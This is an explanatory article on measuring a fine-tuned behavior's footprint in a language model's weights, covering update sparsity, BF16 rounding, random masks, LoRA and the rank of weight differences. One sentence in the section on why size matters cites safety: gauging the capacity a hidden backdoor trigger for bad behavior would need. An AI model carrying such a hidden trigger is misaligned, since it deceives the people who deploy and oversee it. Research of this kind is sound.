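# Measuring the footprint of a learned behavior in weight space

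## What does it mean to measure a behavior in the weights?

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes only the weights. So when developers train a finished network further, for example to make it better at mathematics or to make it answer in French, everything it learns must be in the difference between the old weights and the new ones. A *footprint* is any measure of how much of the network's weights the learned behavior takes up. Researchers have several such measures, and their results for the same behavior can differ by orders of magnitude.

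### The weight difference

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a list of n numbers by a matrix W with m rows and n columns produces a list of m numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. A large model chains hundreds of these multiplications, with simpler operations in between. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and many of its matrices are 12,288 numbers wide.

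The *base model* is the network before training adds the behavior, and θ0 stands for its weights. It may come straight from pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), or its developers may already have trained it to follow instructions. *Fine-tuning* trains the base model further, usually in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, often with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The reward function may be as simple as a program that checks the final result of a math problem.

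SFT gives the model a target for every token of a text that came from elsewhere, while RL often gives only a single number for a whole answer that the model wrote itself. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that RL changed far fewer weights than SFT did.

Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the *weight difference*, or update, written Δθ for the whole network and ΔW for a single matrix. Adding it back to the base model restores the fine-tuned model exactly. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that subtracting it can reduce a behavior. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, on toxic online comments raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled copy of the update from the original model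 lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random change of the same size left the share at 4.8%, so the update contains something specific to the behavior, and its size alone does not explain the effect.

### Directions inside a matrix, and LoRA

Two updates of the same length can have very different internal structure. The standard tool for examining that structure is singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the *singular value*. It takes the part of the input that lies along its input direction, multiplies it by the singular value, and outputs the result along its output direction. The input directions of different pieces are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The number of pieces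 with a singular value above zero is the *rank* of the matrix.

An update ΔW with rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) maps the input (1, 1) to (2, 2), which points in the same direction and is twice as long. It maps (1, −1) to (0.2, −0.2), which is a fifth as long as the input. The singular values are therefore 2 and 0.2, and the matrix is the sum of a strong piece with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and a weak piece with rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). All four entries of the update are nonzero and its rank is 2, the highest possible, but deleting the weak piece removes only about 1% of the update's squared size.

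An update with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has zeros in half of its entries, so it is the smaller edit by a count of changed weights. But its two singular values are equal, so deleting either piece removes half of the update. An update can change few weights and still use many directions, or the reverse.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits the number of directions in a weight update before training starts. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze every weight of the base model and gave each matrix they chose to adapt an update of the form ΔW = BA. For an m×n matrix, B is m×r and A is r×n, so BA is m×n with a rank of at most r. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. Together, B and A have r(m + n) trainable numbers, compared with mn in the full matrix. For a 12,288×12,288 matrix of GPT-3 and r = 4, that is 98,304 numbers instead of about 151 million. Hu and colleagues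 did not expect a small r to work for every task, and gave the counterexample of a task in a different language from the one the model had learned in pretraining.

The developer picks r before training. The figure r(m + n) therefore limits what the update can hold, but it is weak evidence of how much capacity the behavior needed. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained LoRAs of different ranks on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks with 18 language models. Average accuracy differed by 0.003 between rank 1 and rank 64. Over the same range, the number of trainable parameters for one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, grew from 1.2 million to 74 million.

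### A behavior as a score

To measure what a behavior needed, we first have to define when the behavior is present. A behavior is usually defined as reaching a threshold score on a stated test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. A task consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. A program solves the task at level δ if its expected score is at least δ. For example, a behavior could be "solves grade-school mathematics problems with 90% accuracy". Traits can be defined the same way as skills. For the GPT-2 experiment, one could define toxicity as "at least half of the sampled texts count as toxic under a given classifier".

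The size of a footprint depends on the test and the threshold as much as on the behavior in the everyday sense. For example, reaching 90% accuracy may take a much larger edit than reaching 80%.

For comparing a full update with a simplified version of it, the convenient quantity is the *retained gain*:

retained gain = (simplified score − base score) / (full score − base score)

If the base model scores 40%, the fine-tuned model 60%, and the model with a simplified update 58%, the retained gain is 18/20, or 0.9. A value of 0 means the simplified update does no better than the base model, and 1 means it does as well as the full update. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) computes the same ratio from the model's prediction error on unseen text, with the signs reversed because a lower error is better.

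The retained gain can be greater than 1 or less than 0. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers, as in RL, and a second model provides a target for every token, as in SFT. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the base model scored 29.17% and the fine-tuned one 39.38%. They then kept only the strongest 1% of the singular directions in each attention and feed-forward update matrix and scaled what remained back up to the update's original size. The score rose to 41.46%, a retained gain of 1.20. The same procedure lowered the score of a version trained by SFT from 38.33% to 1.67%, a retained gain of −3.

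The difference between those two cases is far too large to be noise in the test. Small departures from 1 are less reliable. On the related test AIME25, the distilled model had gained only 2.7 points, so an extra 0.42 points was enough to raise the retained gain to 1.15.

### Four ways to measure

Given a base model, an update and a score, researchers can measure the footprint in four main ways. They can count the weights that changed; Mukherjee and colleagues define *update sparsity* as the fraction of weights that are the same before and after fine-tuning. They can look at the rank of each ΔW, or keep only its strongest directions and test how much of the behavior remains. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this with a single direction per matrix. They can restrict training to a few adjustable coordinates and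 look for the smallest number that still lets training succeed, which is called the *intrinsic dimension*. Finally, they can count the bits needed to send the update to someone who already has the base model, which gives its *description length*.

In the distilled model of Yu and colleagues, one of these figures is a poor guide to another. About 17% of the weights moved by more than 0.00001, yet the typical update matrix had full rank. And 1% of the directions, suitably scaled, were enough for the whole gain on AIME24.

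### Three things a footprint may describe

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different objects. Suppose a network has a single weight, which is 0 in the base model, and a behavior appears whenever that weight is between 1 and 5. If training stops at 3.7, the update it produced is 3.7. The smallest update that would give the behavior is 1, and the range of weights that show the behavior is 4 units long. Each of these is a fair answer to "how big is the behavior?", and knowing one doesn't determine the others.

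Update sparsity and the rank of ΔW describe the particular update that a training run produced. They are easy to compute because they require only the weights from before and after training. But the update contains more than the behavior. Hu and colleagues compared LoRA updates trained at rank 8 and rank 64 and found that the strongest directions overlapped while the rest did not. They suspected that the rest was mostly random noise that had built up during training. Sparsity and rank would count any such noise as part of the update.

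Intrinsic dimension and description length are meant to measure the smallest update that would give the same behavior. What counts as smallest depends on the stated family of subspaces or the stated way of writing edits down. This update can be very different from the one training produced. Gröger and colleagues replaced LoRA with a single learned vector per layer, added to the network's internal state in the same way for every input. Averaged over their 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the base models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors had 0.04 million parameters in total and the LoRA had 9.2 million, about 230 times as many.

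Nobody can be sure of having found the smallest update, though. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest program that gives a model a certain score is uncomputable, so a successful edit gives only an upper bound on the minimum. Shrinking a trained update until the behavior breaks also gives only an upper bound, because the search starts from one particular update and a smaller one may exist elsewhere.

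The whole set of weights that show the behavior needs measures of its own. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used a simple one, *solution density*. They add random noise to every weight of a pretrained model and record how often the score rises by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, and ε for noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose steadily with model size. Near the weights of the larger models, random sampling finds improvements at a useful rate. Gan and Isola attribute part of the gains to better answer formatting and only part to better reasoning. The density describes only the region of weight space that the noise reaches.

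Gröger and colleagues explored such a region more closely, but in the space of their added vectors rather than all weights. For nine behaviors, they could typically scale a trained vector to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its length, or rotate it by up to 34 degrees, and keep at least 90% of the gain.

The three objects are related. In the one-weight network, the range of good values is wide, so the instruction "set it to 3" works as well as "set it to 3.7" and takes fewer digits. A narrow range would require more digits. A large set of good weights therefore tends to allow a short description, even when the update from training is long and messy.

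### Why the size matters

The oldest reason to care about the size of a learned behavior is storage. Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so that a hundred versions took up 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes. By late 2023, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), people had made hundreds of thousands of these smaller files, called LoRA adapters. Size also bears on whether fine-tuning teaches a model anything or only brings out what it learned in pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues adapted models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some tasks with programs as small as 151 kilobytes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit contains the skill. They also discuss critics of the view that fine-tuning only brings out existing skills, who argue that performance on many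 tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues found that the part of the LoRA update common to all inputs kept 92% of the gain on simple rules the base model could already follow, but only 74% on an arbitrary cipher or lookup table, which the model could not have learned in pretraining. The last reason is safety. Measuring size could help show how much of a model's capacity a hidden disposition, such as a secret trigger for bad behavior, would use, and whether needing that capacity would keep one from arising.

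## How many weights changed, and what does the count mean?

Update sparsity is the simplest footprint, since it only requires counting the weights that changed:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

An update sparsity of 80% means one weight in five changed. The unchanged weights keep their old values, most of which are nonzero, so the fine-tuned model itself is not sparse.

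In May 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues applied this count to published models trained with seven RL methods. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for more than 8,000 RL steps, 86% of the weights still matched the base model's. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the updates had almost full rank.

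The split between RL and SFT doesn't fully explain the difference. SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues count it as RL. It left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. The team concluded that the main factor is how probable the training text already is under the model. The on-policy distillation of Yu and colleagues, which trains on the model's own answers, fits this view. It left 64% to 83% of the weights unchanged across seven models. An exception is one RL-trained model in the same comparison, in which only 35% of the weights were unchanged.

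### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model twice to find out whether the changed weights were enough for the behavior. After an ordinary run, they listed the weights that had changed. They then repeated the run from the base model with the same data and settings, but froze every weight not on the list. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps.

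The second model did at least as well as the first. With PRIME it scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 69.8% for the full run. With DPO it averaged 41.9% over five tests, against 40.3% for the full run. The two models also had similar weights. Within a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights agreed for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all of them agreed within 0.0001.

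The frozen weights agree automatically, which inflates these agreement figures. If the list contained about a fifth of the weights, as it would for the published DPO and PRIME models, the 9.5% that differed for PRIME were almost half of the weights that could differ. The looser tolerance of 0.0001 is also large for these runs. At their learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight would need about 200 full-size steps in the same direction to move that far. So the experiment is good evidence that training only the changed weights is enough, but weaker evidence that training must give them particular values. It doesn't test whether a different or smaller set would have worked.

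### What counts as unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. For some models, the measured sparsity depends heavily on this tolerance. Tightening it to 0.00000001 lowered sparsity from 96.0% to 71.8% for a version of Eurus-7B and from 80.8% to 52.5% for a mathematics model based on Mistral-7B, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeekMath-7B.

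The reason is how the weights are stored. The models were in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps a number's sign, its scale and only 7 bits of finer detail. It therefore has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, and the spacing doubles at each power of two. Between 1/128 and 1/64 (about 0.008 to 0.016), neighboring values are about 0.00006 apart. Between 1/1024 and 1/512 (about 0.001 to 0.002), they are about 0.000008 apart. A tolerance of 0.00001 is smaller than the spacing for any weight above 0.002, so it doesn't affect the count there. Below 0.002, a weight can move to a neighboring value, or past several of them, and still be counted as unchanged.

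Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, made this criticism in November 2025. They gave the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. It passes more than 100 possible BF16 values on the way, and the fixed tolerance registers nothing. They proposed a relative tolerance, under which a weight is unchanged if

|new − old| ≤ 0.001 × max(|new|, |old|)

Two different BF16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so this test passes only if the stored bits are identical.

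With the stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT, but the RL figures are lower and much more spread out. Part of the spread comes from their use of newer models. The effect of the tolerance is easier to see in a single model. DeepScaleR, a small reasoning model trained with RL, has an update sparsity of 78% under the fixed tolerance that Yu and colleagues used and 54% under the relative one.

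### Steps too small to store

A stricter test still compares rounded numbers. In RL training, the software usually keeps two copies of each weight. The optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, updates a precise 32-bit (FP32) copy, and the software rounds that copy to BF16 before each use of the model. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, worked out how many updates this rounding hides.

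The usual optimizer, Adam, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size. A weight with a tiny gradient therefore moves about as far as one with a large gradient, and the step is usually close to the learning rate, which the developer sets. A typical learning rate for RL is 0.000003.

A weight near 0.01 is about 0.00006 away from the neighboring BF16 values, so its precise copy has to move about half that distance, 0.00003, before it rounds to a different number. At 0.000003 per step, this takes about ten steps in the same direction. (Miahi and Belilovsky use a rougher formula for the threshold, |w|/256, and get about 13.) If the steps go back and forth, the stored value may never change. A size of 0.01 is typical, since the median weight in the five models they examined was between 0.0098 and 0.0177.

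Miahi and Belilovsky predicted from the sizes of the weights alone that rounding would hide 95% to 98% of the updates in a single step. They measured about 99%, even though about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients. It is therefore hard to interpret an unchanged weight as one that training did not affect. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported that 72% of the weights in a PRIME run were never updated, but a weight can drift for a long time without its stored value changing.

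Zhu and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by raising the learning rate so that individual steps were large enough to survive rounding, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite a concurrent result by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity but did not improve performance. The learning-rate test is harder to interpret because a higher rate also changes the training itself. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, RL became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005, less than twice the usual rate.

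A model that runs in BF16 uses only the rounded weights, so whatever it learned must be in the weights whose stored values changed. Updates too small to change a rounded weight still matter during training, because they add up in a more precise copy until some of them do change it. Without that copy, rounding would discard them at every step. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training directly in BF16 needs a larger learning rate to make up for the updates that rounding suppresses.

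### One step or a whole run

Several figures from 2026 measure the share of weights that stay the same from one training step to the next. They are close to 99%, well above the figures for published models, which measure something different. Engineers want this number because they often train on one set of machines and generate answers on another, and sending only the changed weights saves a lot of bandwidth.

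Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the per-step figure in four number formats during one RL run of a 30-billion-parameter model:

| Format | Weights unchanged after one step |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0.54% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer spacing than BF16) | 97.57% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 99.39% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 99.93% |

The training step is the same in every row, but it changes anywhere from fewer than one in a thousand weights to nearly all of them, depending on the format. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, and four times as many weights changed in FP16 as in BF16.

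Other measurements in BF16 agree. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *AuroraRL* that one step changed 1.1% of the weights in Qwen3-4B, 1.9% in Qwen2.5-72B and 2.6% in Llama3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, three RL algorithms each changed about 1%.

The changes add up over a whole run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed models of 1 and 4 billion parameters through RL and found that sparsity gradually fell during training. In the PRIME run of Mukherjee and colleagues, sparsity also fell but then began to level off at around 80%. A per-step figure of 99% and a whole-run figure of 54% can therefore both be correct for the same model.

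The per-step changes must fall repeatedly on the same weights, though. If each step changed a random 1% of the weights, 400 steps would reach 98% of them at least once. Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that by the tenth step, about three quarters of the weights being changed had already changed in an earlier step. Rounding causes some of this repetition. Near 0.0005, the values a weight can take are only 0.000004 apart, so nearly every step of 0.000003 will change a weight of that size, while a weight of 0.01 will not change.

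### The same places in different runs

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding amplifies the sparsity but can't fully explain it. The optimizer works in 32 bits, so small steps accumulate, and something has to determine which weights accumulate enough to change. They compared five models trained from the same base model with different data and RL algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of about 0.58 (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with about 0.43 for random sets of the same sizes. The changed weights also formed stripes along rows and columns of the matrices. Zhu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the structure of the base model. As evidence, they report that the overlap fell to chance in layers whose weights they had rotated without changing what the layer computes.

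Mukherjee and colleagues had similarly found that two DPO runs differing only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

The overlap between runs is well above chance, but chance is a slightly low baseline. All of these runs start from the same base weights, and small weights change more easily than large ones, so rounding alone would make the runs agree more often than random sets do. In one distilled model of Yu and colleagues, the smallest tenth of the base weights made up 37% of the changed ones. We can't tell from the overlap how much of the pattern comes from learning and how much from rounding.

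Better evidence comes from gradients, which don't depend on the spacing of stored values in this way. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive the probabilities of a model's own answers are to a small change in each weight. This quantity is called the diagonal Fisher information, written F_i for weight i. They proved that the average gradient g_i for that weight satisfies

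|g_i| ≤ S × √F_i

where S depends on the reward or the target answers and is the same for all weights. If a weight barely affects the model's answers, its average gradient has to be small, whatever the model is learning.

Many weights have a small F because they affect all the likely next words in a similar way. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that makes drinks in general more likely would raise the scores of both "tea" and "coffee" and barely change the choice between them. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model before RL, Zhang and colleagues found that the 1% of weights with the highest F included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. So learning favors certain weights even before rounding.

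Adam largely cancels this preference because it evens out the step sizes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) doesn't, because its steps are proportional to the gradient. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the same models with both. On Qwen3-8B, the version of Adam they used changed about 9% of the weights, and SGD changed less than 0.02%. Average accuracy on six tests, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens, was 55.6% with Adam and 55.8% with SGD. Across all their settings, SGD changed between 0.02% and 0.46% of the weights, with performance similar to Adam's or better.

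The choice of optimizer changed the count by a factor of several hundred but left the scores about the same. This is probably the clearest sign that the count reflects the training run more than the behavior.

### How many weights had to change?

The SGD result also gives an upper bound on how many weights the behavior needs to change, since changing less than 0.02% of them was enough. To look for small sufficient sets more directly, researchers choose a *mask*, a fixed set of weights that training may change, and freeze the rest. They then shrink the mask until performance drops.

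The idea is older than RL for language models. In 2018, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network when trained alone. Finding such a subnetwork took repeated rounds of pruning. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, cite two later results on random masks. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that random masks failed on vision tasks, but Xu and Zhang (2024) found that random masks with only 0.001% of the weights worked for SFT on language tasks.

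Adewuyi and colleagues used RL to train randomly chosen subsets of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They drew 20 random masks, each selecting 1% of the weights to train, and nearly all matched or exceeded full training on mathematics problems and a sorting task. Any two masks had almost no weights in common. Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights and dropped sharply at 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger one.

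If changing any one of 20 nearly separate sets of weights can produce the behavior, no particular set had to change. The overlap between ordinary runs reflects which weights training tends to change, but changing others would also have worked.

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute this to the small steps of RL. Each step may change the model's answers only slightly, and they argue that only a few directions in weight space affect the answers much at that scale. A random set of weights can then reproduce almost any useful step, as long as it has more weights than there are of these directions. They estimated about 44 directions for the sorting task. This estimate fits the success of random masks, but it doesn't predict where they fail. Performance had already dropped sharply with 49,000 trainable weights, about a thousand times the estimate.

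In other experiments, the choice of mask mattered. Zhang and colleagues trained only the weights with the highest F in the base model. Training 0.1% of the weights kept 85% of the MATH500 gain from full RL training, and training 5% kept 99%. Random masks did substantially worse at every size. Yu and colleagues compared a mask of the weights that had changed in an earlier run with a random mask of the same size. On competition mathematics, the best scores were 35.1% with the changed weights, 32.9% with the random ones and 35.5% with full training. Zhu and colleagues got their worst results when they trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to the strongest singular directions of the base matrices. Training the small weights and those outside that half, about 70% of the total, gave almost the same results as full training.

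The learning rate may account for part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues trained their masks with the same settings as the full run. Adewuyi and colleagues searched for a new learning rate at each mask size and used far higher ones than in full training. They used 0.0001 for masks with 1% of the weights and 0.001 for masks with 0.1%, compared with 0.000001 for full training. They also saw training collapse more often with masks. A random mask may work about as well as a chosen one if its weights can change enough, and the chosen weights may need to change less.

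A small count can go with a large update. If only one weight in a hundred moves, but moves a hundred times as far, the update is about ten times as long, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Rounding also hardly matters in that case, because a single step of 0.0001 is larger than the spacing of BF16 values near 0.01.

There is less evidence of this kind for SFT, but it points the same way. In *TopoTuner*, Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026) trained only 1% to 2% of the weights in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and froze the rest, including some of the attention matrices. The results were competitive with full fine-tuning on question answering and sentiment analysis. The researchers weren't looking for the smallest set, so fewer weights might be enough. Ordinary SFT changes nearly every weight, but at least tasks like these don't require that.

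## What does the rank of the weight difference tell us?

Rank measures an update by its directions instead of its individual weights. It is meant to count the components that matter in the singular value decomposition of ΔW. Researchers use different rules to decide which components matter, so the same matrix can have a rank of 1 under one definition and 4,000 under another.

### Four quantities called rank

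Suppose an update is an 8×8 matrix with singular values 8, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0.0000001 and 0. The squares of these values add up to 100, which is also the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. This sum is usually called the *squared norm*.

The *numerical rank* is the number of singular values above a rounding threshold. The seventh value is tiny and probably a rounding error, so the numerical rank is 6. A common default threshold is a fraction of the largest singular value, about 0.0005 for a matrix 4,096 numbers wide in 32-bit arithmetic.

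The *rank at 90% of the squared norm* is the smallest number of pieces, taken strongest first, whose squared strengths add up to at least 90% of the total. The first three pieces reach 64 + 16 + 9 = 89, just short of that threshold, so this rank is 4.

The *effective rank*, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, has no cutoff. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all (here 20) gives the shares 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, ignoring the negligible ones. Then

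effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of piece i. The result here is 4.7. Six equal singular values would give exactly 6, and a single dominant one would give a number close to 1. (Some papers use "effective rank" for the rank at a fixed percentage of the norm.)

The *sufficient rank* is the smallest number of pieces, strongest first, that keeps a stated share of the retained gain. Measuring it requires running the model, so we can't calculate it from the singular values. If the strongest piece has a retained gain of 0.7 and the strongest two have 0.95, the sufficient rank at 90% is 2. If the behavior depended entirely on the fifth piece, the sufficient rank would be 5, even though that piece has only 1% of the squared norm.

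### Full rank and rank one

Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of the weight updates in four models, each trained with a different RL method. The average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. In October 2025, Cai and colleagues reported a result that seems to conflict with this. They kept only the largest rank-1 component of each update matrix, scaled it to the norm of the full update, and added it to the base model. In RL-trained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 99.17% of the reasoning performance on average.

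That percentage is the simplified model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's accuracy. It is more lenient than the retained gain, because the base model can already solve some of the problems. In one run of DAPO, an RL algorithm, Qwen3-8B scored 62.25% on MATH500 after 5% of the training and 80.95% at the end. By this measure, the model already had 77% of its final performance at the 5% point. For several RL algorithms, though, the single direction matched or beat the full update, so the retained gain was also about 1 or higher.

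Both findings can be true of the same update, because a matrix can have one strong piece and thousands of weak ones that are still above the rounding threshold. A piece just above a threshold of 0.0005 has less than a millionth of the strongest piece's squared norm, but each adds one to the numerical rank.

Rounding the weights for storage can produce a high numerical rank by itself. Suppose training made a change of exactly rank 1. Saving the new weights in BF16 rounds each weight separately, and the rounding errors follow no common pattern, so the difference between the stored matrices would have nearly full rank. We should expect a rank above 99% from almost any update, unless the training method forces the rank to be low.

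A rank-1 difference is also larger than the term may suggest. It has one direction in each matrix, and Qwen3-8B has 252 attention and feed-forward matrices, so specifying the full difference takes about 2.7 million numbers.

### How noise inflates rank

Before the work on RL, the main evidence for high-rank updates came from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They trained every weight of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and measured the rank needed to capture 90% of the weight difference's squared norm. After the first 0.25 billion tokens, this rank was already 10 to 100 times what people typically choose for LoRA, and it kept growing. But they found that adding small random noise to a weight matrix gave a similar set of singular values.

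In a rank-1 matrix, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Independent random numbers have no such common pattern, so reproducing them takes every available direction. If an n×n matrix contains independent noise with standard deviation s, random matrix theory predicts singular values spread between about 0 and 2s√n, and a squared norm of about s²n². The strongest direction therefore has about 4/n of the squared norm, which is 0.1% for n = 4,096. Capturing 90% of the squared norm takes about 51% of the directions, or 2,090. The noise level s cancels out of these fractions, so extremely faint noise has the same rank as strong noise.

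For one attention matrix, Biderman and colleagues needed about 2,000 of 4,096 directions to explain 90% of the variance, both before and after fine-tuning, and the difference between the two matrices had a similar spectrum. A matrix of pure noise would need very close to the same number. The update was clearly more than noise, since it made the model better at programming, but this kind of rank can't distinguish it from noise.

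The high and low figures are consistent if the update is a mixture of signal and noise. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO model, the strongest direction had on average 19.3% of the update's norm, or about 4% of its squared norm. Suppose that in a 4,096×4,096 matrix the other 96% were pure noise. The strongest direction would be easy to find because it would be more than six times as strong as any noise direction. The numerical rank would still be nearly full, and the rank at 90% would still be about 2,060. If the behavior depended only on the strongest direction, the sufficient rank would be 1.

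### Stretching the strongest direction

In this experiment, a piece with 19.3% of the norm has to be stretched to about five times its length to match the full update. Ye, Dang and colleagues, in a May 2026 follow-up, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, note that without stretching, the strongest piece would be too small to have an effect. When Cai and colleagues varied the length, performance rose quickly as it increased and leveled off at about 0.7 times the length of the full update.

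So the single direction works when scaled to several times its strength in the trained model. Some of the other strong directions also improved reasoning substantially when used alone. Several directions therefore probably contribute to the same effect in the trained model, and scaling up one of them compensates for leaving out the others.

SFT and ordinary distillation, which trains on answers that another model wrote in advance, did not show the effect. The results on MATH500 were:

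| Training method | Average norm of the update | Strongest direction's share of the norm | Accuracy with that direction alone, relative to the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% |

A relative accuracy of 2.5% means the model solved almost none of the problems. The SFT model started from Qwen3-8B, which could already solve more than half of them early in RL training. The stretched direction therefore removed most of the ability the model had before SFT, along with the gain from SFT.

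The share of the norm in one direction (third column) doesn't explain these failures, since ordinary distillation had a larger share than DPO and did far worse. The accuracies exactly follow the size of the update, with larger updates doing worse. The damage may come from stretching one direction per matrix to the length of the full update. The SFT update is about a thousand times as long as the RL update, so stretching may push the model too far. A fairer comparison would find the best length for each training method.

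Stretching can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT model also did badly when it kept 90% of the directions, which requires hardly any stretching. Its relative accuracy was 46.8%, and the distilled model's was 23.3%. These low scores are surprising, since the weakest tenth of the directions normally accounts for very little of the norm. The experiment shows that one direction can be enough after RL, but it is weaker evidence that SFT needs many.

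There are two proposed explanations for why RL favors a single direction. Cai and colleagues point to training on the model's own answers, which mostly strengthens things the model can already do. Ye and colleagues point out that the gradient of a weight matrix for one token has rank 1. It equals δxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and δ describes how the token's probability depends on the matrix's output, so every row is a multiple of x. But SFT gradients have the same form, and a sum of many different rank-1 matrices can have any rank, so this explanation is incomplete without a further reason why the gradients in RL point the same way.

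### What the strongest direction learns

Much of the gain from the strongest direction seems to come from how the model begins its answers. When Cai and colleagues had the base model continue from the first 20 tokens of the single-direction model's answers, roughly one sentence, it performed almost as well as the model with the full update. The words that RL made more likely included openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "Wait". Such a change plausibly needs few directions, because the base model can already do the reasoning that follows.

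The strongest direction also changes steadily during training. Cai and colleagues extrapolated an update from the first 40% of the DAPO run on Qwen3-8B, and the model with this update averaged 53.3% over six tests. Without extrapolation, the model averaged 46.3% at that point and 53.4% at the end of training. The extrapolation used accuracy on MATH500, one of the six tests, but it would hardly have worked if the direction had been random.

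Ye and colleagues studied what the other directions do by removing them during training. Every ten steps, they reduced each matrix's accumulated update to its strongest direction. They trained one model on number puzzles and another on grade-school mathematics. Reward on the training problems was clearly lower than in ordinary RL, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower. They conclude that the other directions mostly fit the training problems, though with only two models the evidence is suggestive at best.

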